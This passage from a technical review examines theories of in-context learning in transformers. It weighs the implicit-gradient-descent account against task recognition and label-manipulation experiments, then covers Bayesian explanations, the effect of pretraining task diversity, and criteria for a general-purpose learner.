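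Here $W_0$ is the matrix the head would apply without demonstrations, the $x'_i$ are the vectors for the demonstration tokens, and $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the value and key matrices. Each demonstration token adds the product of two vectors to $W_0$, just as each example in a gradient step adds the product of its error and its input to the weights. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

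But the two sums share only their form. An error shrinks to zero once the layer predicts an example correctly, whereas the value $W_V x'_i$ need not be related to an error. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the weights in their construction to make the values equal the errors. Dai and colleagues' derivation doesn't require this, so it applies equally to a transformer with random weights.

The case therefore rests on their experiments, which used two pretrained models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification datasets, four of them about sentiment or subjectivity. For in-context learning, they put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. To make fine-tuning as comparable as possible, they trained the model on the same examples in the same order, took one step for each, and updated only the key and value matrices. They then compared the effects of in-context learning and fine-tuning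 in four ways.

| Measure, averaged over six datasets | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors fixed by fine-tuning that demonstrations also fix | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Similarity of attention within the query, before and after fine-tuning | 0.338, 0.442 | 0.355, 0.434 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the training examples | 0.193 | 0.214 |

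The similarities in the second and third rows are cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Random changes scored about 0 on the second and fourth measures. The third row shows that attention under few-shot prompting was more like the fine-tuned model's than the original model's.

Dai and colleagues consider these results strong evidence for their account, but the first measure is weaker evidence than it appears. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model got 70.5% right without demonstrations and 92.7% with them. The demonstrations must therefore have fixed at least three-quarters of its errors, so a large overlap with the errors that fine-tuning fixed was almost inevitable. The measured overlap was 92%. Across the six datasets, demonstrations raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 55% to 76%, while fine-tuning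 on the same examples raised it to only 64%. One would expect more similar gains if both procedures were doing the same thing.

A random change is also too weak a baseline for the internal measures. Demonstrations and fine-tuning both push the model toward the right labels in the right format, so their effects should be partly similar even if they work quite differently.

Dai and colleagues also tried to use their account to improve the transformer. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which averages recent gradients, so they added a moving average of past values to attention. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average few-shot accuracy on six datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives more weight to recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, so the improvement is only weak evidence for their account.

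### A comparison with untrained models

Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiments on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a stricter baseline. They applied the same measures to a transformer with random weights. Because this transformer has learned nothing, any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must come from something other than a learned procedure.

They also corrected two of the measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without demonstrations. This can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $z$, and prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each at right angles to $z$ and with squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the first change is

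$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert},$$

and the second is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4 although $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. This is higher than either of the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues removed the rescaling, the average similarity in their replication fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

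They compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed attention within the query, rather than comparing the attention patterns themselves. The table shows the corrected scores.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Attention, trained | Attention, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
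| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The untrained model matched or slightly outperformed the trained one on attention outputs in four of the five datasets. The attention scores are mixed, with the trained model clearly ahead on SST-5 and ahead by less on Subj. Deutch and colleagues report that untrained models score at least as well, which is true of the outputs but not of the attention scores. Still, the similarity of outputs is no longer evidence that pretraining teaches a model to imitate fine-tuning.

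They also identified a structural difference, which they call layer causality. When a model reads demonstrations, what happens at a layer depends only on earlier layers, because the forward pass has not yet reached the later ones. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on the gradient of the final loss, which passes back through all the later layers.

Their modified procedure, layer-causal gradient descent, avoids this problem by giving every layer its own loss. It takes the hidden state $h_i^\ell$ after the attention step of layer $\ell$ at token $i$ and feeds it straight into the model's final output step $U$, as if there were no further layers. This gives an early prediction of the next token, and the total loss is

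$$\sum_{\ell} \mathrm{CE}\bigl(U(h_i^\ell),\, x_{i+1}\bigr),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. The procedure blocks gradients between layers, so each layer learns only from its own prediction.

Layer-causal gradient descent resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did. Averaged over six datasets, the corrected similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out less interesting explanations for the increase, such as the much larger gradients their method produces. They also note that the measures assume every layer takes part. A model that used gradient descent in only a few layers could therefore score poorly.

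### Prompting and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues studied LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. They first compared its weights with the weights von Oswald and colleagues had constructed. At LLaMA's size, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices had far fewer entries close to zero.

This mismatch rules out a literal copy of the construction but not the same computation in another form. If we rotate the coordinates of the model's internal vectors and adjust its matrices to match, every attention score stays the same, but most of the zeros in the matrices become nonzero. There is no reason to expect training to favor the coordinates that make the construction easy to write down. A similar objection applies to their finding that GPT-J's in-context learning stayed about the same between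 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its weights kept changing, since different weights can carry out the same procedure.

Comparing outputs avoids this problem. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one to eight demonstrations from each of four classification datasets, then fine-tuned it on the same examples for up to 200 passes. They updated the whole model in some runs and, in others, only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested an implicit model might be. They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on accuracy and on the ten most probable next tokens, because two procedures can choose the same label but differ in the rest of their predictions.

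In-context learning was usually more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster with more demonstrations. Reordering the demonstrations changed its top ten tokens less than switching to any fine-tuned model did. On AGNews, a set of news stories in four categories, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, so it could learn the task but needed far more data. The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was similar in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

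This is good evidence against the strong correspondence, at least for the forms of fine-tuning that Shen and colleagues tried. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on an implicit model, because they could not search every subset of weights that might hold such a model, and fine-tuning a value matrix to predict labels is not the same as taking gradient steps on an unknown inner loss. If the implicit model's parameters exist only in activations, no choice of weight matrix would reproduce its updates exactly.

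### The argument from the order of demonstrations

Shen and colleagues also used the order of the demonstrations as a test. They call an algorithm equivalent to in-context learning if it turns the original weights $\Theta$ into new weights $\Theta'$ such that

$$M_{\Theta}(S_1, \dots, S_N, x) = M_{\Theta'}(x)$$

for all demonstrations $S_1, \dots, S_N$ and queries $x$, where $M$ is the model's output. Equivalent algorithms must respond in the same way when the demonstrations change places. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Language models are sensitive to order, so their in-context learning can't be exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

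The argument is valid but doesn't cover online gradient descent, which takes a separate step for each example. Suppose an implicit model predicts $wx$, starts at $w = 0$ and uses a step size of 0.5. The two examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$, which disagree because of noise. In this order, the first step moves $w$ to 1 and the second moves it to 2.5. In the opposite order, the first step moves $w$ to 2, and the second leaves it there because the error on $(1, 2)$ is zero. A full-batch step moves $w$ to 1.5 in either order.

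Deutch and colleagues make this reply, noting that Dai and colleagues had already trained on the examples one at a time. But Shen and colleagues had also compared in-context learning with two order-dependent methods: stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps on small batches, and Adam, which adapts the size of its steps. They put eight AGNews demonstrations in ten orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied between them. In-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than either method, and results were similar for GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

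The comparison would be more convincing if it had included a single pass through the examples, as a model makes when it reads a prompt. Shen and colleagues measured sensitivity to order every 20 passes and found that it fell as training continued. Over repeated passes, updates from each example can correct the effects of the others, so a single pass could be much more sensitive. A transformer might also weight demonstrations by their position in the prompt, which would make even a full-batch method depend on order. The order test therefore rules out exact equivalence with unweighted full-batch gradient descent, but many other gradient methods remain possible.

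### Why a prompt always looks like a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect prompts to weights in a different way. They consider a transformer block, in which an attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network. Let $x$ be the attention output at the query without the demonstrations, and let $x + d$ be the output with them. The feed-forward network first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W$. The same result follows if the input stays at $x$ and the matrix changes:

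$$W(x+d) = (W+U)\,x, \qquad U = \frac{W d\, x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

Since $x^\top x = \lVert x\rVert^2$, multiplying $U$ by $x$ gives $Wd$, which is exactly what the context added. Every row of $U$ is a multiple of $x^\top$, so $U$ has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Of all the changes that work, $U$ also has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it has no effect on inputs orthogonal to $x$. Blocks with a residual connection, which carries the attention output past the feed-forward network, also need a change to an output bias.

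For example, let $W = (3, 1)$ and $x = (1, 2)$, so the output without context is 5. If the context adds $d = (2, -1)$, the output becomes 10. The formula gives $U = (1, 2)$, and the new weights $(4, 3)$ applied to $x$ also give 10. If the context instead adds $d = (-2, 1)$, the output falls to 0. The formula gives $U = (-1, -2)$, and the new weights $(2, -1)$ applied to $x$ also give 0. If the right answer is 10, the first context removes the error and the second doubles it, but the identity holds for both.

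The identity holds for any shift $d$, whether the shift comes from useful demonstrations, random words or an untrained attention layer, so it can't show that the model is learning. Researchers have to measure the loss to show that the implied weight change lowers it. The change is also specific to each query, because $U$ depends on $x$, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

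Dherin and colleagues go further and describe the weight changes as gradient descent. As the context grows by one token at a time, the equivalent matrix moves through a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$, with $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$. Each change is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\tfrac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W).$$

But this works for any sequence of matrices, because the loss is defined by the change it is supposed to explain. It also has no minimum unless $G_i$ is zero, since $W$ can move in the direction of $G_i$ forever and keep lowering the loss. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the result is purely algebraic. They consider it more important that $G_i$ measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

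They offer two further reasons to think that the changes amount to learning. First, they show that linear attention with suitable weights makes the implied change equal to one gradient step on a least-squares loss, which is again a result about what weights can do. Second, they trained transformers on linear functions and compared the implied changes with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lowered the test loss similarly and moved the weights in closely aligned directions.

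They also looked for a single weight change that could replace the context for many queries. They computed the exact changes for up to 100 queries, found the one matrix that best approximated all of them, and tested it on 100 new queries. The matrix worked better on the new queries when it was fitted to more of the original ones. This resembles learning more than the identity does, because the matrix has to work on queries that weren't used to construct it. But the model had a single layer and was trained on regression, and the comparison with fine-tuning also used only linear functions, so neither experiment tests in-context learning in a language model.

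Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the identity to language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Gemma and Llama lack the biases that the original result used, so the extension changes other parameters. In Gemma, it changes two input matrices of the feed-forward network and a vector that scales the network's output. The proof also covers Falcon and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many feed-forward networks.

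The researchers tested the result on Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a Mars weather forecast from an annoyed robot. For each token of the answer, they computed new weights and ran the model with those weights but without the prompt or the earlier tokens. At high numerical precision, the changed model produced the same tokens as the original model given the full text. At lower precision, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

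This confirms the algebra in a real language model, but the method first runs the model on the full prompt, records every layer's output, and then computes weights that reproduce those outputs. The prompt contained an instruction and no demonstrations, so the experiment did not involve learning a task from examples. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that the equivalence does not show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

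### A decisive test

To show that a pretrained model uses gradient descent in context, researchers would need evidence that it computes errors on the demonstrations and uses them to improve an implicit model. They would first specify the implicit model, where its parameters appear in the activations, and which inner loss it should reduce. They could then check whether those activations move along the negative gradient of that loss from layer to layer.

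The next step would be to change the errors inside the network. Suppose that halfway through the network, the implicit model predicts 3 for a demonstration whose answer is 4. If the network is running gradient descent on a linear model, overwriting the remaining error of 1 with 2 should double this demonstration's contribution to the next update, and setting the error to zero should remove that contribution. A network that instead averages the demonstrated answers, weighted by similarity, has no such error to change. Its output should depend on the answer itself, even when earlier demonstrations already make that answer easy to predict.

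Behaviour alone would not be enough, because a Bayesian learner also changes its predictions more after a surprising example. Researchers would need to compare gradient descent with other algorithms that have as many adjustable quantities, and to repeat the measurements on untrained models. They would also need tasks that the model can't already do. Sentiment classification, which dominates Dai and colleagues' datasets, is a poor choice because web text contains many reviews, and a model trained on it may need the demonstrations only to determine which labels to use.

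## Recognizing a familiar task versus learning a new one

Demonstrations can help a language model in two ways. In task recognition, they show the model which task it faces, and it does the task using what it learned in training. In task learning, the model learns a new rule from the demonstrations. Experiments on models from 2019 to 2023 found both. Even small models could recognize tasks, while task learning improved with model size and with more demonstrations. But demonstrations rarely overrode the model's earlier preferences completely.

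### Changing the labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define the difference in terms of what the predictions depend on. A model that only recognizes tasks uses the demonstrated inputs $x_i$ and the demonstrated labels $y_i$, but ignores which label belongs to which input:

$$p\bigl(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\bigr) = p\bigl(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\bigr).$$

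A few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify the task as sentiment classification, so such a model can do it even if the labels are wrong. Researchers can therefore separate recognition from learning by changing the labels and keeping the reviews the same. The table shows one prompt with its correct labels and with three kinds of changed labels. The last two rows give the expected answer for a new review, "I nearly walked out".

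| Review | Correct | Random | Reversed | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "Dull and far too long" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| "The cast is superb" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "A waste of a good script" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| *Answer by recognition alone* | negative | negative | negative | a guess |
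| *Answer by learning from the pairs* | negative | no rule to learn | positive | bar |

With random labels, a model can only succeed by recognizing the task. With reversed labels, recognition and learning lead to opposite answers, so a model that learns from the pairs will score below 50% against the true labels. With arbitrary labels, recognition is not enough, because nothing in the training text connects "bar" with bad reviews.

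### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) made the theoretical case for recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They applied the argument from hidden sources to few-shot prompts, and called the source of a document its concept. For example, a short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model can infer the same concept and answer "Polish".

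The difficulty is that a prompt doesn't look like a biography. After "German", a real one would probably mention physics, not Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still find the right concept if each demonstration provides enough evidence to outweigh these unnatural joins. Let $\theta^*$ be the intended concept and $\theta$ a rival. After $n$ demonstrations, the odds of the rival are

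$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\, e^{\,n r_n},$$

where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival's probability shrinks toward zero. Suppose that each demonstration contains 1.2 nats of evidence for the intended concept and that each join costs at most 0.7. Then $r_n$ is at most $-0.5$, and 20 demonstrations reduce the rival's odds by a factor of at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Longer demonstrations help because they add evidence without adding joins.

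To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents were more accurate when given more or longer demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, or when it contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and real language models are also sensitive to order.

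In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as one would expect if the model can only choose among tasks it learned in training. But training on five concepts does little to make a network learn anything more general. The theory doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training data.

Later theoretical work also emphasized recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a finite number of demonstrations is enough for in-context learning when the training data is a mixture of tasks, and concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) object that such proofs assume a model that matches the distribution of language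 almost perfectly. They also criticize an earlier analysis for implying that demonstrations always make the task clearer, when few-shot prompts sometimes do worse than zero-shot ones. They attribute these failures to some tasks being much more common than others. In the formula above, a rival task with a prior 1,000 times that of the intended task remains more probable after 13 demonstrations that each provide 0.5 nats of evidence for the intended task.

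### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, provided the best-known evidence for recognition. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations with either correct or random labels. The paper counts 12 models because they used each one in two ways. The direct method picks the most probable label given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

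Random labels in the demonstrations lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more.

| Change to the demonstrations | Further loss, compared with random labels |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences instead of task inputs | 3 to 16 points in most settings |
| Random English words instead of the task's labels | 5 to 16 points (direct), 0 to 2 (channel) |
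| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Little or no benefit left over a zero-shot prompt |

The demonstrations therefore seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs, the labels and the format looked like. One of the models, MetaICL, had received extra training on few-shot prompts from many datasets, and random labels lowered its score by less than one point. Min and colleagues suggest that this training led it to rely on the simplest cues. They conclude that language models do not seem to learn new tasks at test time if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, but that they do if learning also includes adapting to a format and a set of labels.

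Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. With random labels, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. In classification, it lost nearly 10 points when every label was wrong. Several models that used the direct method were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels couldn't lower their scores much. A more basic problem is that the tasks were familiar. If a model ignores the labels on a task it can do without them, that doesn't show it would ignore them on a task it had to learn from them.

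### Reversed and arbitrary labels

Wrong labels affected larger models much more. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five model families with 16 demonstrations per class. They reversed a growing share of the labels and averaged the results over six two-way classification tasks. The accuracy of small models fell only slightly and often stayed above 50% even when every label was reversed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the reversed labels perfectly would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% as large.

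With reversed labels, GPT-3's accuracy fell to chance but not clearly below it, so the labels stopped it from applying what it knew without getting it to apply the opposite rule. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of its later models, so the best evidence that size matters comes from Google's PaLM models, which differed only in size. The accuracy of one PaLM model fell to 31%.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". The large models lost little accuracy, much less than the small ones. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored much higher.

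Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, improved the smallest PaLM model's accuracy by 9.6 points with "foo" and "bar" as labels. But after tuning, no PaLM model fell below chance with reversed labels. The tuning used natural labels, so it probably taught the models to rely on the meanings of those labels. Instruction tuning can't always have this effect, because text-davinci-002, from an instruction-tuned family, followed reversed labels better than PaLM did.

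Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition and arbitrary ones to measure learning. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. For arbitrary labels, they used numbers, letters or symbols and removed any wording that described the task. They reassigned these labels for every prompt because even "0" had a negative association.

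Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with model size and the number of demonstrations, but only in the larger models. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another.

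This is good evidence that recognition and learning are separate abilities, but the random-label test may underestimate recognition in large models. If a large model learns from the pairs, random labels will mislead it. Recognition could then improve with model size while accuracy on this test stays flat.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognize a familiar task and to learn a new one compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition correlated with worse in-context learning. They also got two small models, combined adaptively, to outperform a model with more than twice as many parameters.

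A model that succeeds with arbitrary labels may still be drawing on a task it already knows. It may recognize that the reviews differ in sentiment and learn only that "bar" stands for the negative ones. Pan and colleagues accept that this could be an advanced form of recognition. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, 2026) develops a theory along these lines, in which demonstrations help a model retrieve similar tasks, including ones it can combine into a more complex task. If most new tasks are combinations of familiar parts, recognizing a task and learning a new one differ in degree.

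### A task the model could not know

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, created a task that could not have been in any training data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. A model might know in general how writing styles differ, but it could learn these two people's styles only from the prompt. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than chance, and the larger ones did best. Of the other models tested, only one small instruction-tuned model failed to beat chance.

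This is stronger evidence of learning than the tests with "foo" and "bar", because both the class names and the rule separating the classes were new. It contradicts the broad claim that language models don't learn new tasks at test time. It gives less evidence of how far such learning extends, since sorting messages between two people is a simple task.

Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment using a more sensitive measure than accuracy, the log likelihood of the right label. Accuracy depends only on which label the model considers most probable. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model's answer is still correct, but the log likelihood falls by 0.46. The researchers measured log likelihood for every number of demonstrations that fit in the context. This took no extra computation, because a model processing a prompt already predicts each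 label from the text before it.

They then reversed the labels and measured entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain. The table shows the results at the longest context for SST-2 film reviews and AG News stories.

| Model | Random labels: fall in log likelihood, SST-2 | AG News | Reversed labels: rise in entropy, SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
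| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Random labels almost always hurt performance when the model could do the task at all. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations, so Min and colleagues' fixed 16 demonstrations would have hidden some of it. Sensitivity to random labels still doesn't prove that a model is learning a task, because a model that detects random-looking answers may just imitate the randomness.

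With reversed labels, the models did better than chance at predicting the reversed answer, but they stayed less certain than with correct labels. This gap levelled off with more demonstrations, so a few more would probably not have closed it. Telling the model in the prompt that the labels were reversed helped at first, then stopped making a difference. Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from pretraining have a lasting effect, and they reject Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override them. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as overriding. A model that gives the reversed answer with 70% confidence has changed its decision but not fully adopted the new rule. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, because the table shows that the larger LLaMA-2 model had the smaller gap on SST-2 but the larger gap on AG News.

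The plateau is also a problem for the Bayesian account. Suppose a model gives the usual label a probability of 0.9 under the normal task and 0.1 under the reversed one, and assigns the reversed task a prior probability 10,000 times lower. Each reversed demonstration multiplies the odds of the reversed task by 9. After five demonstrations the odds are about 6 to 1 in its favour, and after ten they are over 300,000 to 1. An ideal Bayesian learner would soon be as certain as with ordinary labels. It would stay uncertain only if it assigned a higher probability to another explanation, such as a careless labeller.

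The models also gave more weight to later examples. When Kossen and colleagues switched the labels halfway through the prompt, either from correct to reversed or from reversed to correct, the models leaned toward the second rule, although each prompt contained equal numbers of both kinds of label. They count this as evidence against the idea of a conventional learner, which would treat all its examples equally. But favouring recent material helps predict ordinary text, because documents change subject.

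### How many training tasks it takes

Researchers can't easily tell which tasks are new to a language model. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided this problem by training transformers on a fixed set of $M$ linear regression tasks. Each task was a weight vector with eight components, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples, always with new inputs and noise.

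Two estimators show what a network might learn. One is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training set, which averages the $M$ weight vectors according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}\; w^{(i)},$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, which is optimal when any weight vector from the normal distribution could occur.

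The two estimators can give very different answers on new tasks. For example, each task might have a single weight, with only the weights $-1$ and $1$ in the training set. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments, and a new task produces three examples, each with an input of 1 and an output of 0.4. The first estimator puts almost all its probability on the closer training task, so it estimates a weight of 1.00. Ridge regression estimates $1.2/(3 + 0.25) \approx 0.37$.

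With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the estimator limited to the training tasks. They did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks they moved toward ridge regression, and with enough of them they nearly matched its accuracy on weight vectors not used in training.

Raventós and colleagues located the change by giving the networks more training data without adding tasks. The extra data made the networks rely more on the training set when there were $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks or fewer, and behave more like ridge regression when there were $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more. The threshold was lower with stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, and higher for bigger networks and for tasks with more dimensions.

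The transformers above the threshold solved new tasks because they did not fully minimize their training loss. The estimator restricted to the training tasks would have had a lower loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. The networks still behaved like Bayesian learners, but with a prior much broader than the set of tasks they had seen.

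This helps explain why Xie and colleagues' networks failed on new concepts, since they were trained on only five. It also suggests that recognition and learning are better distinguished by how broad the learner's prior is. The rule for updating on the examples is the same in both cases, but a learner with a narrow prior chooses among a few known tasks, while one with a broad prior can fit tasks it has never seen.

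### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) explains which of these strategies a network adopts as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A network may not adopt the strategy with the lower training loss if that strategy is much more complicated than the alternative.

The regression experiments show how such a trade-off could work. To predict as if only the training tasks existed, a network has to store eight numbers for each task, or 512 numbers for 64 tasks and 262,144 for $2^{15}$. Ridge regression uses the same procedure however many tasks there are. The advantage of memorizing also shrinks as tasks are added, because a larger sample of weight vectors is harder to tell apart from the full distribution.

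Lack of space doesn't seem to fully explain the switch. The main network had about 1.6 million weights in its layers, so in principle it could have stored the list. The examples were also informative enough to identify the task. By a rough calculation, 16 of them contain about 22 bits of information about the weight vector, and picking out one of $2^{15}$ tasks takes 15 bits. Memorizing could therefore still have lowered the loss at the threshold, but the networks learned the simpler procedure. A bias toward simpler procedures would explain this, and also why weight decay lowers the threshold and larger networks raise it.

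The order of events during training also fits this account. Raventós and colleagues found that in smaller networks trained on up to about 1,000 tasks, predictions first moved toward ridge regression and then away from it. Each fourfold increase in the number of tasks roughly doubled the training time before this turning point. The pattern resembles the transient in-context learning that Singh and colleagues observed.

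Above the threshold, longer training brought the networks closer to ridge regression, even in runs of 2 million steps. This result doesn't support a simple version of the trade-off, in which the benefit of a lower loss adds up over training while the penalty for complexity stays fixed. In that case, a network should eventually memorize any finite set of tasks. Either the networks would return to memorization only much later, or something else also helps to set the threshold.

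It is hard to tell whether language models are above or below such a threshold. Web text contains a huge variety of small tasks but, as Raventós and colleagues note, very few examples in the format of a few-shot prompt. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists among current research topics the effects of training diversity and how far test tasks can differ from training tasks. The regression experiments also use "new" in a narrow sense, since every new task is another linear function with weights from the same distribution.

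### Longer prompts

The number of demonstrations can help separate recognition from learning. Identifying a familiar task usually takes only a few, and Min and colleagues saw little improvement after eight. Learning a new rule should keep improving with more demonstrations, as it did in Pan and colleagues' larger models. Kossen and colleagues' experiments stopped when the context was full, so the plateau they found applies to the context lengths of 2023. Many-shot prompting, which uses hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, gives a model far more evidence against its earlier preferences.

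Long contexts can also hold a grammar book, and researchers have used one to test how well models translate to and from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with so few speakers that almost no Kalamang text exists online. The model has to learn the vocabulary and rules from the book, though it can draw on what it learned about grammar and translation in training. The book contains both explanations of the grammar and Kalamang sentences with their translations, and researchers disagree about which of these enables the model to translate.

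A model that uses the book's explanations has learned a rule from a description and can apply it to sentences unlike any in the book, while a model that uses the parallel sentences may only be matching words and phrases, much as an induction head would. Overall translation scores don't distinguish between the two. A fairer test compares the full book with versions that contain only the explanations or only the parallel sentences, and includes new sentences that need a rule the parallel sentences don't illustrate.

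## Whether a next-token predictor is a general-purpose learner

Transformers can learn tasks outside their training distribution if training covered enough closely related ones, but they have failed on simple combinations of tasks they had learned well. They also lose whatever they learned from a context once it ends. A next-token predictor is therefore not a fully general-purpose learner. How close it comes depends on its training data and on the software that manages its context.

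### Four criteria

Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, distinguishes few-shot learners from general-purpose ones. A few-shot learner adapts quickly to new tasks that resemble its training tasks. A general-purpose learner works across a wide range of tasks, as gradient descent does when engineers use it to train networks on photographs, speech or chess positions. Comparing in-context learning with gradient descent suggests four criteria for a general-purpose learner:

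1. It learns tasks unlike those in its training.
2. It keeps improving as it sees more examples.
3. It isn't tied to one kind of data, such as text.
4. What it learns can last and accumulate.

The first two follow the definition in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). A learning algorithm is a function that takes a set of examples and a query, and predicts better as the set grows. It is general-purpose if it does this on a wide range of tasks. A network's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset must therefore rise with more examples to show that it is learning from the context. A network that scores 90% from the first query onward is applying what it learned in training.

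In his thesis, Kirsch sets a stricter standard, arguing that an AI system that can't improve its own learning algorithm can hardly count as general. The four criteria leave out this requirement because gradient descent wouldn't meet it either. Gradient descent also accumulates knowledge imperfectly, because training on new data can overwrite what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

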